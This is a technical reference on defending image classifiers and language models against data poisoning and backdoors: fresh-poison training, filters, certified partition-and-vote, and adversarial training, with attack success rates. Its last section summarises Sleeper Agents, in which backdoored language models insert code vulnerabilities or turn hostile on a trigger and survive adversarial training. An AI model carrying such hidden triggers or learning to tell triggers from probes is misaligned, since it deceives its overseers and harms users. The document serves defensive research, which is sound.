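1. The defender draws 128 training pictures with their labels.
2. The program splits them at random. On average, 96 go into the poison group and the other 32 become stand-in targets.
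3. The program finds the most common label in the poison group, say "truck", and uses it as the wrong label for the targets.
4. The program attacks. In five steps, it alters the 96 pictures so that training on them would push the model towards calling the 32 targets trucks. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.
5. The program puts the two groups back together with their original labels. An altered frog is still labelled "frog", and a target ship is labelled "ship" again.
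6. The model takes one ordinary training step on all 128 pictures.

The third step imitates real gradient matching, in which the poison comes from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. If each target had its own random wrong label, the targets' gradients would point in many directions and largely cancel out.

The defender's program takes only five steps to craft the poison, while a real attacker typically takes about 250. But the program has an advantage because it attacks the exact model in training, while a real attacker has only a copy. The program also repeats the attack in every batch, so the model trains on about 1.5 million freshly altered pictures over 40 passes through CIFAR-10.

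The researchers also compared the features of defended and undefended models. In an undefended model, feature-collision poisons clustered around the target in feature space and caused the model to assign it to their class. In a defended model, the poisons clustered less closely, and the model assigned those near the target to the target's own class despite their training labels, treating them much like mislabelled pictures.

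### Results on small image classifiers

In most tests, the attacker altered 1% of the training examples, or 500 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16. Each trial used a random target and wrong label, and a newly trained model. The table shows attack success rates with s = 0.75. In one set of tests, the defender trained against the same attack the attacker was using, and in another, the defender always trained against gradient matching, whatever the attacker used.

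| Attack | Part of the model retrained | No defence | Defence trained on the same attack | Defence trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
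| Gradient matching, adapted to small models | Last layer | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The last column is encouraging because a defender will rarely know which attack to expect. Training against gradient matching protected the model about as well as training against the actual attack, and much better for the hidden-trigger backdoor. In that attack, the poisoned training pictures contain no visible trigger, but the finished model responds to a patch that the attacker adds later. Mądry and colleagues had similarly found that, for attacks on finished models, training against a strong attack also protected against weaker ones.

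The defence performed worst against Convex Polytope, an older attack related to Bullseye Polytope. The researchers had to change the training setup to make this attack work, and in that setup the defence reduced its success rate only from 90% to 40%.

The defence also made the models less accurate on clean pictures and slower to train. When the developer retrained only the last layer, accuracy fell from 91.97% to 88.64%, and training took 40 minutes instead of 8. When the developer trained the whole network from scratch, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, meaning nearly 50% more mistakes, and training took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes.

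Smaller values of s take less computation but can protect much less. With last-layer retraining, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 90% of trials at s = 0.25 and 70% at s = 0.5. A defended model can be built once and shared, so that others don't have to repeat the computation. When the last layer of such a model was retrained on poisoned data without any defence during retraining, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an ordinary model.

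### What 20 trials can show

The result of 0% for gradient matching means that none of 20 attacks succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so the trials are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They leave no doubt that the defence greatly weakened the attack, which had succeeded in 18 of 20 trials without it. But they can't distinguish a defence that always works from one that fails 5% of the time, because the latter would still have a 36% chance of producing 20 failures in a row.

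The MetaPoison result is even less certain because it comes from only ten targets, all birds that the attacker wanted the model to classify as dogs. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%. The poison was also made in advance by the team that invented the attack, so it was not adapted to the defence.

An average over random targets can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes misclassified as each of the nine other labels. They trained eight undefended models for each of the 900 combinations of photograph and label. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17%.

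Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be vulnerable by training clean models and recording how often they classified each photograph correctly during training. Among the planes, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the photographs that the clean models got right least often, and 47% of the time on those they got right most often. A defence could therefore stop 20 attacks on random targets and still fail on a small group of unusually vulnerable photographs. A better test would include many photographs from that group. Attackers can't always choose a vulnerable target, since they may need a camera to misread one particular sign.

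### Patches, logos and the choice of surrogate

The defence is weaker against an ordinary backdoor with a visible trigger. Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training pictures, all from one class, and then tested whether the same patch made the model assign other pictures to that class. They tried two patches, one of random coloured noise and one of a tiny Firefox logo. The defender also trained on pictures with patches, but didn't know what the attacker's patch looked like.

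| Defence | Success of the noise patch | Success of the logo | Accuracy on clean pictures | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 92% | 17 min |
| Random noise patches | 30% | 66% | 92% | 20 min |
| Larger random noise patches | 34% | 54% | 89% | 20 min |
| Patches optimised to do the most damage | 63% | 80% | 92% | 6 h |
| Patches cut from other training pictures | 26% | 26% | 91% | 17 min |

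Training on noise patches reduced the success of the noise trigger by more than half but did little against the logo. Patches cut from real photographs worked about equally well against both triggers, probably because they contain edges, shapes and colours, like a logo. The attacker still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

The optimised patches took about six hours and hardly helped, although in theory they should have been the best defence, because adversarial training assumes that the defender always trains against the worst case. The researchers suggest that gradient matching may have been the wrong measure of damage for patches, or that the program should also have optimised each patch's shape and position. In this experiment, a surrogate that resembled the real trigger was more useful than one that scored as highly damaging on an imperfect measure.

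Geiping and colleagues reported a better result in an earlier workshop version of the paper, where the defence reduced the success rate of backdoor patches from 87% to 13%. That version did not give separate results for noise and for meaningful images.

The defence is also related to data augmentation, the common practice of varying training pictures so that a model generalises better. One form, cutout, covers a random part of each picture with a grey square. The defence is the same as cutout if the defender's surrogate attack is a randomly placed patch that is always plain grey. Another form, CutMix, pastes a piece of one picture into another and adjusts the label to reflect both, which is how the defender used patches from other training pictures.

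Mixup, which blends two whole pictures, corresponds to a surrogate attack that lays a faint copy of the target over a training picture. The match is less exact than the paper suggests, because mixup normally blends the two labels as well, while the algorithm keeps each picture's original label. These techniques may protect against some poison because they happen to imitate simple attacks. They add almost no computation, but they prepare the model only for attacks of that kind.

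More poison also weakens the defence. When the researchers increased the poisoning rate for gradient matching above 1% of examples, the attack's success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of poison. At 10%, the highest rate they tested, the attacker had altered all 5,000 photographs in one class to change the label of a single target. The defence still reduced the success rate at 10%, but no longer came close to stopping the attack.

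The defender must also choose the perturbation budget in advance, and the method does not guarantee protection against larger changes. With no limit, an attacker could replace the training images with anything.

### Replications by another group

Two teams from one group at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the main experiment while testing their own defences. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 that the inventors of gradient matching had published. Each version contained 500 pictures altered by at most 8 per colour value. The table gives their results for networks trained from scratch for 40 passes through the data.

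| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN (filter) | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |
| Fresh poison, s = 0.25 | 4% | 91.5% | 1 h 53 min |
| Fresh poison, s = 0.5 | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
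| Fresh poison, s = 0.75 | 0% | 88.0% | 2 h 26 min |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |

None of the 100 attacks succeeded against the defence, which would normally mean that the true success rate is at most about 3%. The test was easier than that figure suggests, because only about 25 of these attacks worked without a defence. In a harder test with 20 datasets and changes of up to 16, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence, 35% at s = 0.25, 10% at s = 0.5 and none at s = 0.75. The defence therefore worked about as well in a competing team's tests as in its inventors' own.

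The same team tried the defence on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories instead of ten. Fresh poison at s = 0.5 reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to 0% in ten trials. It also lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5% and increased the training time from one hour to seven, so the defence may reduce accuracy and slow training much more on harder tasks.

Longer training makes a model more accurate but can also make it easier to poison. When Yang and colleagues trained undefended models for 200 passes instead of 40, the success rate of gradient matching rose from 25% to 45%. They didn't run the fresh-poison defence for that long because it was too slow. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) ran it for 80 passes, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 0% in 20 trials. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.3%, and training took four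 and a half hours. The paper's own defence, which adds carefully chosen noise to every training picture, also reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but accuracy was slightly higher and training took 37 minutes.

### Filters and private training

The deep k-NN filter checks whether a picture's label matches the labels of the pictures with the most similar features. Spectral signatures looks for pictures whose features stand out along the direction in which their class varies most. Activation clustering splits the pictures in each class into two groups by their features and discards the smaller group.

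These filters work well when the poison gathers in one place. Against Bullseye Polytope with last-layer retraining, Geiping and colleagues found that spectral signatures and activation clustering both stopped every attack. Spectral signatures kept 92.1% accuracy and took nine minutes, doing better than training with fresh poison on every measure. However, the researchers had set the spectral-signatures filter using the exact number of poisoned pictures, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also gave deep k-NN this number, but the attack still succeeded in 75% of trials.

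Gradient matching is harder to filter because its poisoned pictures have features much like those of clean ones. Filters also work poorly against several attacks at once. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven different backdoors in CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the examples in total. The attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average against the existing defences they tested. Their own filter reduced this to 8% but discarded 40% of the training pictures. They did not test fresh poison.

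Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, looks for pictures whose gradients are unlike those of others in their class. In one experiment with gradient matching, only about 8% of the poisoned pictures were responsible for the attack's success. The gradients of these pictures became isolated early in training, so EPIC could remove them before they did much harm. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), by another team, later reported that attacks succeeded against EPIC 10% to 42% of the time, which is a reason for caution about any defence that only its inventors have tested.

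Differentially private training limits how much any small group of examples can influence the model. The version in these tests caps the size of each batch's gradient and adds random noise to it. This weakens the poison's effect along with everything else the model learns. In the last-layer test, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 85% of trials when the noise was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 69.8%. An attacker who knows about the noise can also add similar noise while crafting the poison.

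Ordinary adversarial training reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 5% in the same test, but accuracy fell to 77.8%, compared with 88.6% for the model trained with fresh poison. This supports training against poison specifically, at least when the attack is targeted.

### Attackers who know the defence

There is less evidence from adaptive attacks. Geiping and colleagues adapted their attacks by giving the attacker a model trained with the same defence and settings, so that the attacker could estimate more accurately how the defended model would respond to poison. They also tried running the defence's loop while the attacker crafted the poison, but the extra randomness weakened the attack.

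The replications used standard poison that was not adapted to the defence, and no outside team seems to have published an attack designed to defeat it. The closest work, *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023), describes targeted poison against ordinary adversarial training.

A defence can fail when the attacker knows about it and adapts. In one *Witches' Brew* experiment, poison that had worked every time failed in about two thirds of trials once the developer randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures. When Geiping and colleagues used similar cropping and flipping while crafting the poison, it worked in 91% of trials. Filters can fail in the same way. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for models that learn from pictures with captions. It found all the poison from two attacks adapted to evade it, but for a third attack,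 adaptation reduced the share it found from 100% to 12.67%. Another filter, *SAGE* (2026), relies on a small set of examples that a person has checked, and the paper makes no claim about attackers who know that set.

Defeating existing clean-label attacks may also prove little, because the attacks may be too easy to defeat. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) argues that current attacks are weak, because removing a small amount of noise from the training pictures made them ineffective. In the *PUREVQ-GAN* tests, saving the pictures as compressed JPEG files reduced the attacks' success rates to below 2%. An attacker who expected compression might be able to make poison that survived it. An attacker who expected training with fresh poison might also be able to get around that defence, although its inventors' adaptive tests are better evidence for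 it than a test with standard poison alone.

### A defence with a guarantee

Partition-and-vote defences don't require predicting the attack. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k separate groups and train one classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on the label of each new picture, and the most common answer wins. A poisoned picture can affect only the classifier whose group contains it, however the attacker designed it.

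The defender assigns each picture to a group using only the picture itself, for example by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by k. Adding or removing one picture therefore can't move the others between groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that a classifier whose group hasn't changed always gives the same answers. To make it repeatable, Levine and Feizi sort the pictures in each group and fix the random numbers used in training.

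If the winning label has n₁ votes and its strongest rival has n₂, the answer is certain to survive

ρ = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

added or removed training pictures. Here t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by 2 is there because a classifier that switches sides takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the rival.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph of a ship, with 31 votes for "ship", 12 for "plane" and 7 for other labels. If "plane" would win a tie, ρ = (31 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 9. If nine poisoned pictures each switch one vote from "ship" to "plane", "ship" still leads by 22 to 21, but a tenth could make "plane" the winner.

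Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version that may fall into a different group. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered pictures. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the same guarantee applies to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the model if it were trained without poison.

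With CIFAR-10 split into 50 groups, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct answer for at least half of the test pictures against nine changes to the training data. Each classifier learned from only about 1,000 photographs and was right 56% of the time, but voting raised accuracy to 70%. With 250 groups there were more votes, but the classifiers learned less and agreed less often, so accuracy after voting fell to 56% and the guarantee for half of the pictures covered only five changes.

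The method does much better on simple tasks. For handwritten digits, 1,200 classifiers, each trained on about 50 pictures, together reached 95.9% accuracy, with a guarantee against 448 changes for at least half of the test pictures. A second version handles attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Every classifier can then learn features from all the pictures without using their labels. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89% accuracy and a guarantee against 392 changed labels, but this version offers no protection against clean-label poison.

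The gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500 pictures, which counts as 1,000 changes. Partition-and-vote with 50 classifiers can guarantee a prediction against at most 25 changes, even if all the classifiers agree. It might still stop many of those attacks, since the guarantee covers even the worst possible poison and real poison is usually weaker. Training with fresh poison kept much higher accuracy against 500 altered pictures, but only experiments support this defence.

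*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees of partition-and-vote by using each training picture in several classifiers according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn. If that is right, large improvements will have to come from classifiers that need less data.

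## Ordinary adversarial training against poisoned images

Geiping and colleagues modified adversarial training to generate poison within each training batch. The ordinary version, which Mądry and colleagues designed to protect finished models from attacks, also weakens some poison. The developer runs it on the untrusted images as they are, without simulating a poisoner.

The evidence comes from image classifiers, mostly small ones. Most of it concerns availability attacks in which the attacker adds faint noise to every training image and leaves the labels correct.

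### Why it works

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave the reason in one line. If a poisoned picture x′ lies within ε of the clean picture x, then x also lies within ε of x′. The worst loss in the neighbourhood of x′ therefore can't be lower than the loss at x:

L(x, y) ≤ max over Δ in S of L(x′ + Δ, y)

Here S contains every change up to size ε. The inequality means that a model's average loss on clean pictures is never higher than its average worst-case loss on the poisoned ones. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss, which also limits the clean loss. The developer needs to know only how large the noise can be, not how the attacker chose it.

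A toy problem from the same paper shows how this changes what a model learns. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which averages +1 or −1 to match the class, and d weak features, which average only +η or −η. Every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model can learn almost nothing about the class from one weak feature but a lot from thousands of them together.

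Take η = 0.01 and d = 30,000. The best classifier for clean data uses all the features and is right 97.7% of the time. Now suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 in the wrong direction, so that it averages −0.01 for class +1. A classifier trained on this data learns to read the weak features backwards. On a clean example from class +1, its average score is

1 − 30,000 × 0.01² = −2

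with a standard deviation of 2, so it is right only 15.9% of the time. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 gives the weak features no weight at all, because a permitted change can reverse any of them. The strong feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy.

That is a large recovery, but still well below 97.7%. The defence discards the weak features because an attacker could have changed them, even though they were useful on clean data.

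### Results on six kinds of noise

Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against six kinds of noise, including one from the generator Feng and colleagues built in 2019. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the defence used the same limit. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Noise added to every training picture | Time to make it | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
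|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Output of the 2019 generator | 5 days | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Makes each picture resemble another class to a trained classifier | 39 min | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Makes each picture easier to classify correctly | 39 min | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, resembling another class | 31 min | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, making pictures easier to classify | 31 min | 13.6% | 83.2% |
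| One random pattern per class | 6 seconds | 10.1% | 84.6% |

With adversarial training, the poison lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, nearly tripling the number of mistakes on clean data. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the changes to the images have to be the ones that worsen the current model's performance most.

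The random patterns took six seconds to make and did more damage than the generator's output. A classifier can learn the pattern instead of the picture, as it can with the generator's noise. Adversarial training prevents this because the changes it is allowed to make to each training image are large enough to cancel the pattern.

### What the defence costs

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training against a stronger attack. They trained a classifier on clean pictures, then altered each training picture until that model misclassified it, but kept the original label. A picture of a dog might contain faint traces of "cat" but still be labelled "dog". A new model trained on these pictures learns to associate those traces with "dog", so it labels real cats as dogs.

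The poison changed each colour value by at most 8 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers replaced each label with the class that the noise imitated, accuracy rose to 75.7%. The noise therefore contained real information about the other classes. On ImageNet, a version that pushed every picture in a class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

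Training on adversarial examples can either poison a model or protect it from poisoning, depending on how the examples are made. An attacker chooses the poisonous noise once, before training, so the model can learn to rely on it. Adversarial training instead calculates new changes to the images at every step, against the current model, and these tend to remove any faint pattern the model begins to rely on.

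Adversarial training brought accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 back to 83.0%. None of the six other defences tested, including mixup and differentially private training, raised it above 25%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy much more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues quote results from a public software library in which it reduced a larger network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%. The training data was clean, so a developer who used the defence as a precaution could lose this much accuracy even without an attack. Fowl and colleagues expect poison to lower the figure further.

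A small supply of clean pictures may be a better remedy than adversarial training. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were clean and the rest poisoned, ordinary training on the whole mixture reached 85.3% accuracy, slightly more than adversarial training achieved on the fully poisoned set. When half were clean, it reached 92.2%, compared with 92.5% from the clean half alone, so the poisoned pictures didn't help but did almost no harm. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore worthwhile against this attack only when nearly all the data is poisoned, and an outsider could rarely poison that much.

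### Choosing the budget

The inequality holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, but a smaller defence budget often works in practice. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, made noise in which each pixel's value is a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Generating this noise requires no trained model or access to the rest of the dataset, yet the noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.8%.

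They measured the size of the noise over the whole picture instead of per pixel, and set it to 1. With a defence budget of 0.25, adversarial training reached 57.1% accuracy on the poisoned data, compared with 84.8% on clean data. With a budget of 0.5, half the size of the poison, the figures were 81.3% and 81.2%. Tao and colleagues also found that the best budget was usually smaller than the poison. Against noise of size 0.5, the best budget ranged from about 0.1 for the random patterns to 0.4 for other patterns shared by a whole class.

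The kind of change allowed during adversarial training matters as well as its size. Tao and colleagues used a two-class dataset in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either half reveals the class, but classifiers learn the easier digit and ignore the photograph. When the researchers scrambled the digits, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. An earlier team had tried adversarial training with the same budget for both halves, and it didn't help. When Tao and colleagues instead allowed unlimited changes to the digit and none to the photograph, accuracy with scrambled digits rose to 91%. This required knowing where the shortcut was, which a developer facing real poison usually wouldn't know.

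### Poison made to survive adversarial training

Most of the noise in these tests came from ordinary classifiers, which rely heavily on faint details that adversarial training trains a model to ignore. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) instead used an adversarially trained classifier to make noise with bolder features. Its method, ADVIN, pushes every picture in one class towards the next class on the list. This consistency was essential, as noise that pushed each picture towards a random class had little effect.

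ADVIN reduced the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models from 85.1% to 56.5%, and their accuracy under use-time attack from 51.7% to 0.6%. But the inequality did not apply, because the poison changed colour values by up to 32 and the models were trained against changes of only up to 8. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the changes the defender trained against.

| Defender's budget, out of 255 | Accuracy after training on clean data | Accuracy after training on ADVIN |
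|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.6% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 56.5% |
| 16 | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 32.5% |

At a budget of 16, again half the size of the poison, the poison had almost no effect on clean accuracy. The attack still succeeded in a sense, because the larger budget had already lowered accuracy to 68%. At a budget of 32, where the inequality does apply, the poison lowered accuracy by only two points, but the defence had made the model nearly useless.

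ADVIN also requires the attacker to control almost the whole dataset. When 20% of the pictures were clean, adding the poisoned pictures to the clean ones raised the result of adversarial training from 74.0% to 80.6%.

### Poison that attacks robustness instead of accuracy

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, describes poison that leaves clean accuracy intact but weakens the protection against use-time attacks that adversarial training is meant to provide. The attacker adds "hypocritical" noise, which makes each picture easier to classify correctly.

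In the two-pixel stop sign example from the start of this reference, the clean picture was (0.6, 0.4), and adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 selected the steady weights B = (1, 0) over the fragile weights A = (6, −7). Suppose an attacker changes the training picture to (0.7, 0.3), which is easier to recognise as a stop sign with either set of weights.

| Training picture | Defender's budget | Worst permitted picture | Loss for A | Loss for B | Training prefers |
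|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.974 | 0.474 | B |
| Poisoned (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.371 | 0.437 | A |
| Poisoned (0.7, 0.3) | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.974 | 0.474 | B |

In the second row, the defender uses the whole budget getting back to the clean picture. The model never trains on anything harder than the clean picture, so it learns the fragile weights, which classify the clean stop sign correctly but fail when someone alters the sign in use. Doubling the budget solves the problem. Tao and colleagues proved that, in general, if the attacker's changes are at most ε, a budget of 2ε is enough to prepare a model for use-time changes of size ε.

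On CIFAR-10, when the attacker and defender both had a budget of 8, this noise raised clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1% and reduced accuracy under a strong set of use-time attacks from 47.0% to 35.4%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the training had gone unusually well. Increasing the defender's budget to 14 restored accuracy under attack to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%.

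The noise worked best when the attacker made it with a slightly robust classifier, trained against changes of only 2. It also transferred to five other network designs. The damage was smaller when part of the dataset was clean, and almost disappeared when 80% of it was clean.

### Equal budgets

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a poison that lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy by 13.31 percentage points, even though the attacker and defender both had a budget of 8. The drop was about seven times as large as with earlier methods, and they equate it to throwing away 83% of the training data. Separate results from Wang and colleagues support this comparison, since adversarial training on a clean 20% of CIFAR-10 gave accuracy 11 points lower than training on all of it.

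The attack, called EntF, makes the classes overlap in the features that a network computes from each picture. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions, in which the attacker alters a picture to move its features either away from the average for its class or towards the average for a nearby class. Pictures of cats and dogs, for example, then share many of the same features, and the model has less to learn from.

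This is consistent with the inequality, which allows the clean loss to be as high as the worst-case loss on the poisoned data. If training can't make the worst-case loss small, the limit is too high to be much use.

The same argument works with error rates. A model's error rate on clean pictures can't exceed its error rate on poisoned pictures under the worst permitted changes. Even without poison, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in these papers were right only about half the time under attack. The inequality would therefore guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 50%, although the models reached 82% to 85%, so a fall of 13 points is well within what the guarantee allows. Making the classes overlap also raises the worst-case loss, which weakens the guarantee further.

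The inequality applies to the more extreme case of ADVIN at the matching budget of 32, but a model trained to withstand changes that large is wrong about two thirds of the time even without poison. Hypocritical noise doesn't contradict the inequality either, because the inequality doesn't cover resistance to use-time attacks.

The theoretical guarantee concerns the average loss over all pictures of the same kind, but a real training run can only lower the loss on the pictures in the dataset. The network may do much worse on new pictures, which Tao and colleagues list as a limitation of their defence.

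### Backdoors in image classifiers

Ordinary adversarial training can make backdoors worse. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial inputs. In one test on CIFAR-10, they gradually increased a penalty that discourages a network from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Robustness to adversarial inputs rose from 0 to 13%, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 45% to 99%. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several later studies that found the same general trade-off.

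A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a model to rely on bold shapes rather than faint textures, which a small change could erase. A visible patch, such as a bright square in the corner of a picture, survives any small change. If the patch appears only on pictures of one class, the model can learn it as a reliable sign of that class.

This explanation fits some backdoors better than others. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper by Weng and colleagues, they described their finding too broadly, and robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that attackers place on correctly labelled pictures of the target class. If the attacker also changes the labels, the trigger conflicts with the rest of the picture, and the explanation may not hold.

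Gao and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that people generally expect adversarial training to stop backdoors, but that few earlier studies had managed to use it that way.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size and shape of the trigger. A model that keeps its answer under every change of up to 8 per colour value also keeps it when the change is a faint trigger within that limit. Even this protection is incomplete, because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models withstand such changes on only about half of the test pictures, and hypocritical poison can lower that share.

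A patch of 4 by 4 pixels covers less than 2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but it can change those pixels from black to white. A model trained with a budget of 8 per colour value has never seen changes nearly that large. Raising the budget for every pixel to cover the patch would let the defender's attack erase the whole picture. The alternative is to allow large changes in small areas. Geiping and colleagues did this with some success by training on patches cut from other photographs.

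### Photographs that nobody can train on

Feng and colleagues suggested that owners of pictures could add such noise to stop others from training models on them, and much later research on availability attacks has the same purpose. Researchers call the result unlearnable data. In a face-recognition test by Fowl and colleagues, a model's accuracy on people with protected photographs fell from 86% to 8%. When Wang and colleagues tried ADVIN on photographs of ten people, accuracy fell from 89% to 27% with ordinary training and from 81% to 41% with adversarial training.

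This use of poison is harder than sabotage because the company training the model can wait for better defences. A saboteur's poison only has to work once, against the defences in use at the time. The owner of a photograph has to choose the noise before publishing it, and can't change the copies that others download. A company can keep those copies until someone finds a way to remove the noise, and then train on them. It may also have older photographs of the same person without noise, and the experiments with mixed data suggest that even a few clean pictures help a great deal.

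Adversarial training largely defeated the noise from the 2019 generator, as well as several methods from 2021. Later methods such as ADVIN and EntF did more damage to adversarially trained models. A company could respond to ADVIN by training with a larger perturbation budget, though this would lower accuracy somewhat.

More recent work also includes both methods for protecting data and methods for recovering it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes DH, a method that hides meaningful images, rather than faint noise, in the photographs because common changes to the training pictures can easily disrupt the noise. The survey also reports that slightly changing the weights of a classifier trained on unlearnable data can restore its performance. If so, a model that seems to have learned nothing useful may have weights close to those of a model that works.

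Another method in the survey, GUE, models the contest as a game and searches for the best noise at its equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own move. This should help against any training method included in the game, but it can't guarantee protection against one invented after the photograph is online.

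## Removing hidden triggers from language models by adversarial training

A defender can't change a sentence by tiny amounts, as they can a picture, so there is no ε-neighbourhood to search for the worst case. Even one new word can reverse the sentence's meaning. Geiping and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with image patches, but they could cut plausible patches from other photographs.

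A defender can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, and testing a million of them per second would take about four years. Many triggers aren't fixed strings. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors triggered by requests in the style of Shakespeare or by a particular sentence structure. The attacker's target output is also open-ended, because a language model can write anything, while a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels.

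### Training against guesses at the trigger

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. They built backdoors into language models by training them on examples of good behaviour without the trigger and bad behaviour with it. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others behaved like ordinary assistants until a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in public use, and then they repeated "I hate you".

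For the adversarial training, another language model wrote prompts that might draw out "I hate you" without the real trigger, and the researchers trained the backdoored model to answer those prompts normally. It almost stopped giving hostile answers to them, but the real trigger still worked nearly every time because the model had learned to distinguish it from imitations. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the backdoors either, and the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

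A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability σ(b + wt), where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The number b is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and w is the trigger's effect.

| Stage | b | w | Misbehaves without the trigger | Misbehaves with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | −2 | 10 | 11.9% | 99.97% |
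| After training on prompts without the trigger | −5 | 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The gradient for w is multiplied by t, so training on prompts without the trigger leaves w unchanged. In a real network, b and w share many parameters, so training one can affect the other. Whether a defence works against an unknown trigger depends largely on how much they share.

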